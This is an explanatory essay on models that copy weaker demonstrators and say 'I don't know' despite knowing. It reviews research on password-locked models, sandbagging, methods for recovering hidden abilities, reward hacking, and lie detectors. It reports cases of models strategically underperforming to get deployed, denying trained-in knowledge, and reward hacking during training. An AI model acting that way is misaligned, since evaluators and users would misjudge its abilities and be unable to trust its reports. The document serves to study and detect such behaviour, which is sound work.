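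The problem persists in current coding agents, which can read and edit a whole project and test their own work. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Each task was to fill in missing code that could easily contain a memory error. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Five leading models wrote working, secure code 35.4 percentage points less often on average when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. In a second test, agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to finished ones that they didn't need to use. The average gap between having secure and insecure applications nearby was 7.8 points.

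The agents seem to have copied particular patterns from the neighbouring applications, rather than judged the project's programmers to be careless and written code to match. When the neighbours had only flaws of kinds that couldn't occur in the new application, the security of the new code changed little. If the agents had lowered a general estimate of the programmers' skill, any sort of flaw should have had some effect. The evidence is limited, because even relevant flaws lowered the share of secure applications by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours.

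Users also often want an assistant to copy the surrounding code. A programmer who joins a project usually follows its conventions, and an assistant trying to be helpful might do the same. When asked why they had written the insecure code, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases, although a model's account of its own choices may not be accurate. For one model, GLM 5.3, an instruction to follow the project's style doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the harm compared with that instruction, but it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The warning apparently made the agents less inclined to copy any code, good or bad.

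The agents often knew enough to write safer code. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review the insecure code they had just written, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. An assistant that used everything it knew to serve its user's aims would have applied that knowledge while writing the code, so the just-persona hypothesis doesn't describe these agents well either.

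## Does the hidden ability survive, and can training bring it back?

Coding agents that can find the flaws in their own insecure code clearly know enough to write more secure code. Most poor answers are harder to interpret, because a model that has copied weak demonstrators may have the ability without using it, may have lost it, or may never have had it. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers hide an ability themselves, in a way they know how to reverse, and then test whether other methods can recover it.

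### A model with a password

In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned capable models on two kinds of example:

$$D=\{(x,\,y):y\sim\pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\,y):y\sim\pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is the answer to copy. The answer comes from a strong model, $\pi_{\text{strong}}$, when the password is present, and from a much weaker one, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$, when it is absent. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would not respond to just any extra sentence.

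Training on the weak examples is ordinary behavioural cloning of a demonstrator who knows less than the learner. The strong examples let the researchers measure the learner's true ability by typing in the password. On competition mathematics, a locked model solved around 3% of problems without the password and around 45% with it. The researchers could then try to restore the ability without the password and calculate how much of the gap they had closed, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. For example, training that raised accuracy from 3% to 40% would close 88% of the gap.

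| Task | Strong model | Weak model it copied | Good examples used to restore the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (3,837 problems) | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (12,500 problems) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with faulty code (3,726 cases) | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's explanations |
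| Multiple-choice exam questions (15,439) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | the correct answers |

On the mathematics task, the team tried prompting the model with up to ten solved problems, paraphrases of the password and two common tricks for getting round a model's training. Only the password, or something very close to it, raised accuracy. A tester who relied on the other prompts would have badly underestimated the model.

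### One good example was often enough

Fine-tuning worked much better. On the three tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The model saw that example hundreds of times, and the team chose the number of repetitions that gave the best test score, which slightly inflates the result. But a model can't learn to program from one worked solution, however often the solution is repeated, so it must already have had the ability. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

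The recovery also spread between subjects. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and examples from either programming or mathematics helped with both. This worked even when each subject had its own password. A model that copied the weak model on some subjects also did badly on a subject left out of that training, so a learner may extend a demonstrator's incompetence to areas where it never saw the demonstrator perform.

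Larger models have given similar results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained to copy an 8-billion-parameter one regained its full performance after training on a single correct demonstration, although the same training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still calls fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability.

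Recovery was incomplete in two cases. On the task of explaining faulty code, the fine-tuned model never reached the level it showed with the password. The strong model had learned this task partly by comparing its own better and worse answers, which made it better at the task than the reference explanations alone could. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own answers as training examples, the gap almost disappeared.

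The case that matters more for imitation is the one where the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model that often made mistakes. The locked model ended up better than Llama but often far below its true ability, no matter how many examples it saw. Developers who test for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning a new model on an older model's answers could therefore underestimate what the new model can do.

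All these models learned their skills before they learned to hide them. To see whether this order made recovery easier, the team trained tiny models on an artificial task, applying simple functions one after another. Some learned the task first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. The second group also recovered, but needed two to four times as many examples. Copied ignorance from fine-tuning resembles the first, easier case, because the model has already learned most of what it knows before fine-tuning starts.

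### What remains inside the model

Fast recovery suggests that fine-tuning hid the ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, had already concluded this from experiments on artificial tasks. They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities, and that a few more training steps on a related task can bring those abilities back.

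Retraining always leaves some doubt, since the examples might teach the model something new. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, avoided this by leaving the weights alone. They recorded a locked model's internal activity on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $v$. While the model ran without the password, they changed its activity $h$ at a few layers:

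$$h\;\mapsto\;h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

This replaces the activity's component along $v$ with $t^{*}$, its average value when the password is present. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on new multiple-choice questions. Each edited layer gets the same $t^{*}$ for every question, so the edit can't be supplying the answers.

The lock behaved like a threshold switch. In one small model, the value along $v$ was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero covered 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the gap. This could explain why researchers who tried smaller adjustments concluded that the method didn't work.

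Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored the hidden ability with an edit at a single layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. By their account, the early layers produce a signal to underperform and a later layer uses it to determine the answer, so the edit has to come between the two. The edit failed at every layer when the password lock rewrote the model's whole internal state across many layers. In that case, they restored the ability by inserting the internal values that the password would have produced.

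Most of these locks were made by training models to give wrong answers, not to copy a weaker model. The exception is Le and colleagues' programming tests, where the examples without the password came from a weak model. The edit worked on three code models in those tests, but less reliably on a general one. Finding the right value for $t^{*}$ also requires a few cases in which the model performs well. A model that had copied ignorance in ordinary training would have no password to produce them.

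An ability survives copying only if the learner had it before it started to copy. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable, and trained an untrained network to match the same outputs. When they later trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The result was the same when the hidden skill was multiplication and division.

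The derivation of the best possible copy covered only a model's outputs. A learner can match an ignorant demonstrator almost perfectly and still have much of its own knowledge in its weights. But a new network trained from scratch on that learner's answers will show the same ignorance and have no hidden knowledge to recover.

### Unlocking a model with bad examples

In some settings, Greenblatt and colleagues improved a locked model without good examples, by training it repeatedly on a few of the weak model's poor answers. In a follow-up, members of the team trained a mathematics model to imitate a two-billion-parameter model. They then trained it for 200 steps on the smaller model's answers to two problems, long enough for it to memorise those answers. Its accuracy on other problems rose well above what it had been after the imitation training.

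The effect was small compared with that of good examples and depended on the model and task. For instance, it appeared in mathematics but not in a programming model that had learned to imitate poor solutions.

The same thing happened in models that had copied a weak model with no password involved, so the password was not the cause, and the effect is directly relevant to ordinary imitation. Adding noise to the weights did not raise performance, so random damage to the lock didn't seem to be the cause either. The wider evidence on noise is mixed. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that noise improved two password-locked models, while Le and colleagues found that it failed on all eleven of theirs.

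The best-supported explanation is that even a bad answer contains some good steps. The learner's hidden strong behaviour predicts these steps better than its imitation of the weak model does, so memorising the answer strengthens the strong behaviour a little. Training only on the tokens that the imitation predicted better reduced the effect by about half.

The other half remains unexplained. One reader suggested that the model comes to treat the memorised answers as exceptions and goes back to its older behaviour on everything else. This would fit the finding that 64 weak examples had less effect than two, since 64 look less like exceptions. A member of the team replied that it was unclear why the model would forget how widely the weak behaviour had applied. These experiments were quick and preliminary, and they are better evidence that the ability was still there than that this is a good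 way to recover it.

### An answer the model never gives earns no reward

Developers who have no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version in which the locked model attempted 640 problems, a program kept the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those before trying again. The process ran for 50 rounds.

This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code, provided that the weak model was good enough. It recovered much less in mathematics, where Pythia 1B and a faithful copy of it hardly ever solved a problem. It failed when the model had learned to imitate a source of random tokens.

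As with Granite, which never learned to abstain on mathematics problems because it hardly ever did so, reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model gives. The usual comparison with the group's average can be written as

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $n$ is the number of answers in the group. If every answer in the group is wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is true of four methods, including the one it proposes.

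If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table compares a model that is right once in 10 tries with one that is right once in 100,000.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one right answer, if $p$ is 1 in 10 | Chance of at least one right answer, if $p$ is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (a typical group) | 57% | 0.008% |
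| 640 (one round) | almost 100% | 0.6% |
| 32,000 (all 50 rounds) | almost 100% | 27% |

If 1 in 10 of the model's answers is right at the start, the first round produces about 64 right answers, as many as the program keeps, so the model trains almost entirely on right answers and soon produces more of them. If only 1 in 100,000 is right, the whole run has a 73% chance of never producing one. Even if a right answer turned up, the program would keep it along with 63 wrong ones.

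Rates this low can arise without extreme suppression at any single step. If a solution has five steps and the model takes the right step only a tenth of the time at each point, it will get the whole solution right once in 100,000 tries on average. This problem is therefore much worse for long tasks than for short questions.

Practitioners also run into this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the problem with a small model that had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten arms of ten points each. The model never succeeded at the start, and none of the four methods they tried raised its success rate above zero, although three had features meant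 to help when rewards are scarce. All four worked on a smaller network where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

The same model learned to solve the large networks when the researchers mixed in easier ones with five arms of five points. Networks with only two arms didn't help, because they taught the model to check two arms and stop. Both this model and one with a hidden skill need a first success to build on, but the one with the hidden skill should then improve faster because it doesn't have to learn a new skill. If a model always says "I don't know" to the harder questions, suitable easier problems might be questions that it still answers some of the time.

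### Why copying a weaker model can help

A weak demonstrator can also provide the first successes. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained capable models to underperform on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to restore the models' full performance using only weaker models as supervisors.

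Supervised fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, reliably brought back the hidden ability. Fine-tuning alone recovered nearly all the performance when the supervisor was moderately weaker than the model, but not when it was much weaker. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Success depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, because otherwise it could perform well in training and underperform again afterwards.

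Imitation moves a model towards its demonstrator's level, which can be up or down. This is why copying a weaker model helped, even though Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the ability in the same way. Suppose a model could solve 80% of a set of problems but currently solves one in 100,000, and its supervisor solves 30%. A perfect copy of the supervisor would also solve 30%. This is far below what the model can do, but a group of eight answers would now contain at least one right answer 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning could then reward the right answers and raise the model's score above 30%.

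The learner may also outperform its supervisor straight away if it trains only briefly on the weak answers, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen signs of the same benefit in mathematics, where fine-tuning on 16 answers from a somewhat better model made later reinforcement learning much more effective. Stopping the fine-tuning before accuracy peaked worked best. One possible reason is that longer copying makes the model's attempts less varied, leaving reinforcement learning fewer different attempts to choose from.

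Starting with genuine attempts probably also makes reward hacking less likely. If a model hardly ever answers correctly, most of the answers a weak judge rewards will be ones that fooled it, and training will reinforce those.

On this account, a weak supervisor helps mainly by getting the model to try. A demonstrator who says "I don't know", even honestly, doesn't do this. To restore the abilities of a model that has copied ignorance, a developer might therefore do better to train it on mediocre attempts at the questions than on carefully judged abstentions.

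### How far the results apply to copied ignorance

Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which their models may differ from models that hide abilities naturally. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, but natural hiding might depend on context in much more complicated ways. The team also trained the weak models to imitate the strong model's answers so that they would at least attempt each task, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on. A natural case might lack these. And because the team trained the locked models directly on strong answers, the strong behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring out.

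In the slides for a talk, *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, their co-author Krasheninnikov (2024) called the results a moderate reason to doubt that a model could hide an ability where good examples exist, and a weaker reason where developers can only judge the model's answers.

Later experiments support the concern that training with a password leaves strong behaviour too easy to restore. In 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Its full performance was easier to restore when the training had included examples of good answers given with a password. Reducing the share of these examples made the underperformance more persistent. The researchers suspected that practising good answers had kept them easy to elicit.

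Copied ignorance has no password, which should make it harder to undo than these results suggest. But it is also often narrower, since a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to some trivia questions still answers others and so regularly practices stating facts. None of these recovery experiments used a model that had copied "I don't know". A simple test would be to take a model like the Llama that refused to give four in five of the answers it knew, fine-tune it on a few dozen of those answers, and see how many of the others came back.

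The researcher would need to choose the learning rate carefully. It controls how far each training step moves the weights, and experiments in 2026 showed that it can distort such results. The experimenters gave models an unwanted behaviour that appeared only under certain conditions, then trained them on good behaviour under other conditions. High learning rates often removed the unwanted behaviour, while lower ones left it largely intact even after much longer training. In some cases where 100 steps were enough at a high rate, 6,000 were not enough at a rate ten times lower, although simple scaling would suggest about 1,000. A hidden ability could therefore seem hard to recover at one learning rate and easy to recover at another.

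High rates often also damaged the models' other abilities, though about 40 examples were often enough to repair most of the damage. Related experiments found that almost any further training removes many artificially implanted behaviours, including training a model to talk like a pirate. A researcher should therefore check whether irrelevant training would produce the same recovery before crediting it to good examples or well-chosen rewards.

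## Is a copied "I don't know" dishonest, and is it sandbagging?

If a little further training brings an answer back, the model presumably still had it when it said "I don't know", so the denial was false. Whether the denial was also a lie or sandbagging depends on how those terms are defined. It also depends on what the model knew and was trying to do, which researchers can't observe directly.

Suppose a user asks a model which river runs through Zaragoza, and the model replies "I don't know". Before fine-tuning, it named the Ebro ten times out of ten. Most of the people who wrote its fine-tuning examples didn't know the answer and said so. The model still uses the fact elsewhere, for example by recommending the path along the Ebro when a user wants a walk in Zaragoza.

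### Applying the definitions

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The river reply probably involves no such intention. The model learned to say "I don't know" because those words followed similar questions in its examples, and its loss would have been just as low if nobody had believed them.

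Some philosophers think that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. One example is a witness who, out of fear of the defendant, gives false testimony that nobody in court will believe. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". By that definition, the river reply is a lie if it is an assertion and the model doesn't believe it. But the reply is about the model rather than Spain, and a model could store the fact that the river is the Ebro without having any belief about whether it knows this. It would then be harder to say that the model was contradicting itself.

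In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) wanted a standard that outsiders could check without settling what an AI system believes. They define an AI lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for truth. The river reply benefits nobody, so it isn't a lie in this sense either. But they also propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such, whatever the reason for making them. Researchers have found internal signals of familiarity in several models, so a system could probably have recognised that this denial was doubtful, which would make the reply a negligent falsehood.

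The same standard almost never requires a system to share information and always allows it to stay silent, so "I won't answer that" would be acceptable, though no more useful to someone who wants to know the river. Developers could avoid the falsehood by telling writers to skip questions they can't answer.

*An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", and includes an example very close to copied ignorance. A company accidentally trains its model on transcripts of weaker models taking a well-known exam. The new model then gives more probability to the weaker models' wrong answers and scores below its real ability. The essay doesn't count this as sandbagging, because neither the company nor the model was trying to gain anything from the low score. For the same reason, the river reply isn't sandbagging. In an ordinary conversation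 the definition wouldn't apply anyway, because it covers only evaluations.

The strategy behind sandbagging can be the developer's. If a company chose ignorant writers so that its model would fail a test of dangerous knowledge, the result would be sandbagging even if the model had no aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a case where the strategy seems to be the model's own. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

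The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gives conditions for misalignment that don't mention strategy. A model is misaligned if it outputs A when the user would prefer B, could have output B, and can tell users who want A from users who want B. A hidden ability counts if prompting or a relatively small amount of fine-tuning brings it out. The river reply meets these conditions, but it wouldn't if the user had asked the model to play a child who had never heard of Spain, because then the user would want "I don't know".

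The table applies these definitions to the same reply, given during a test, for four different reasons.

| Why the model says "I don't know" | Lie, if lying requires intent | Lie, if it doesn't | Negligent falsehood | Sandbagging | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know | No | No | No | No | No |
| It copied people who didn't know | No | Only if it believes that it knows | Probably | No | Yes |
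| Its developer chose ignorant people to copy, to get a low score | Not by the model | Only if it believes that it knows | Probably | Yes, by the developer | Yes |
| It wants a low score so that it will be deployed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the model | Yes |

A model that copied ignorant people by accident could have exactly the same weights as one whose developer chose those people on purpose. Examining the model could not then show whether sandbagging had occurred. An investigator would have to find out why the developer chose that data.

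Some researchers use "sandbagging" more loosely. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) told the AI judge that labelled their data to ignore intent. Under the judge's rules, a model lies if it denies knowing something despite clear evidence that it knows it, and the judge labels such denials "sandbagging". The river reply would therefore count as both a lie and sandbagging. Reports of how often models sandbag are hard to compare unless they state whether their definition requires a motive.

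### A false statement or a form of words?

The best reason to call the reply dishonest is that it harms people who rely on it, whether or not there is a motive behind it. The user forms a false belief about what the model can do and may stop looking for the answer. A developer who accepts thousands of such replies will misjudge what the model is fit for.

It might be fair to call the model dishonest even if the process that produced "I don't know" never used the stored fact. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know to be false. We might say that the company has lied, even though she hasn't. Similarly, the user is dealing with the whole system, which had the answer.

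The best argument on the other side is that the model is only reproducing a phrase. Under a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls commonly accepted, a speaker states something only if they intend their hearers to take the words in a standard sense. A model that has learned which sentence follows which sort of question may have no such intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions, not its beliefs, and judges that some models trained to underperform unless given a password probably engage in little deception. Taylor and colleagues, who trained a large model to copy a small one, thought their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

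*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) adds some support by finding that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. If "I don't know" works the same way, it is a stock phrase that carries no information about the model using it. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, signals of familiarity with a name helped determine whether the model declined to answer, so its refusals did depend partly on what it knew. Copying an ignorant demonstrator makes refusals depend less on what the model knows.

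People also use false sentences as formulas. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" when she is upstairs isn't lying, on the traditional definition, if the visitor takes it to mean that this isn't a good time to call. But chatbot users take "I don't know" literally, not as "the people I was trained on didn't know". Developers want them to, because a model that admits ignorance only when it is ignorant is easier to trust when it does answer. Treating the reply as a formula may clear the model of lying, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to leave the reply uncorrected.

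### Do false denials make a model less honest elsewhere?

A few false denials about rivers would matter much more if they taught a model to be dishonest in general. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that something like this should happen when developers train models to deny having preferences. A model that learns to put policy ahead of accuracy when reporting its preferences may give less accurate self-reports on every subject. The argument relies on experiments with kinds of bad behaviour other than denying what a model knows. In one, training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. In another, honest behaviour fell by more than 20% when as little as 1% of the training samples were misaligned.

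A closer test in 2026 found that the effects of training on wrong answers spread little to other topics. Researchers showed Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to argue whether each author was male or female and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy of the model on its correct arguments and another on its incorrect ones, then asked both about topics that Chinese models are trained to censor. In another comparison, they used only correct arguments and reversed the final answer for one of the copies. Training reduced the use of the Chinese government's framing by about 14 percentage points, whether the answers in the training data were true or false. The result was the same with Gemma 3 27B.

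Many of those false answers may have been mistakes, which would not teach a model to contradict what it knew. The researchers therefore selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. A classifier applied to the model's internal activity identified the right gender in 74% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on these arguments made the model's answers on censored topics slightly more dishonest, but had no effect on a test of lying under pressure. This is weak evidence in either direction, because there were so few examples and the classifier was often wrong.

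They also compared ways of handling withheld information. The model had sometimes inferred privately that a user was a teenager, then answered without mentioning it. Training on answers that revealed such inferences did not produce significantly different results from training on answers that hid them. This is closer to copied ignorance, but leaving out a guess about someone's age is different from denying knowledge.

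The insecure code may have had a different effect because a model associates planting security flaws with malicious people, but associates a wrong guess only with being wrong. If so, copied ignorance should do little wider damage. The people who wrote "I don't know" were being honest, and a model that generalised from their character would become more honest. The danger would be greater if the examples showed a speaker who clearly knew the answer and denied it. Another possible side effect is a lack of confidence, which spread in Wu and colleagues' experiments on first-person reactions.

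### Asking a model whether it lied

If models could recognise their own false denials, developers could find those denials by asking. Hopkins and colleagues used prompts to get models to lie in 12 settings, some of which involved denying an ability, and then asked whether they had lied. The score was how often a lie ranked as more suspicious than a truthful reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were near chance. Models did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

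*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in two Qwen3 models that had learned to give false answers about Chinese politics. When the researchers presented a model's own answers as another model's work, the model spotted the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking for a confession was less reliable. The larger model tended to confess to true statements, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

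This technique probably wouldn't work on the river reply. A model can check a false claim about Xinjiang against what it knows about Xinjiang, but a transcript in which someone answers a question about a river with "I don't know" gives it nothing to check, because the reply is false only if that speaker knew the answer.

Trained denials also seem harder to detect than prompted ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing this. One model used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence into French. When the user asked about gender directly, it wrote in its private reasoning that it knew and should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

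Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that read a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to words. When prompts made models lie about trivia, the detectors had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, averaged over lies and honest replies so that 0.5 is chance. On 13 models trained to deny various hidden behaviours, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. One detector, which reads internal activity while the model answers "did you lie?", still scored 0.85 when a prompt, instead of training, made a model hide the user's gender, so the training itself seems to have made the denial harder to detect. Another AI model that read the trained models' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. A model that had copied "I don't know" from people might have no such reasoning to read.

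They also asked two of Taylor and colleagues' models whether they had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Both had, but one said yes and the other said no. The original Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, also said yes, so even the correct answer is poor evidence. A tester would learn more by asking for the river in other ways, such as in a multiple-choice question or as part of a walking route.

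Suppose three models each score 40% on a geography test and answer "I don't know" to every other question. One never learned the other answers, one copied people who didn't know them, and one is holding back so that it will be deployed. Their results look the same, but they need different remedies. The first needs to be taught the answers. The second needs better examples, or a little further training on real attempts. The same training might only seem to fix the third if it can tell training from ordinary use, so its developer would also need to find out what it was trying to achieve. A developer who mistook holding back for copied ignorance could trust a model that is still hiding what it can do, while one who made the opposite mistake would search for a motive that doesn't exist.
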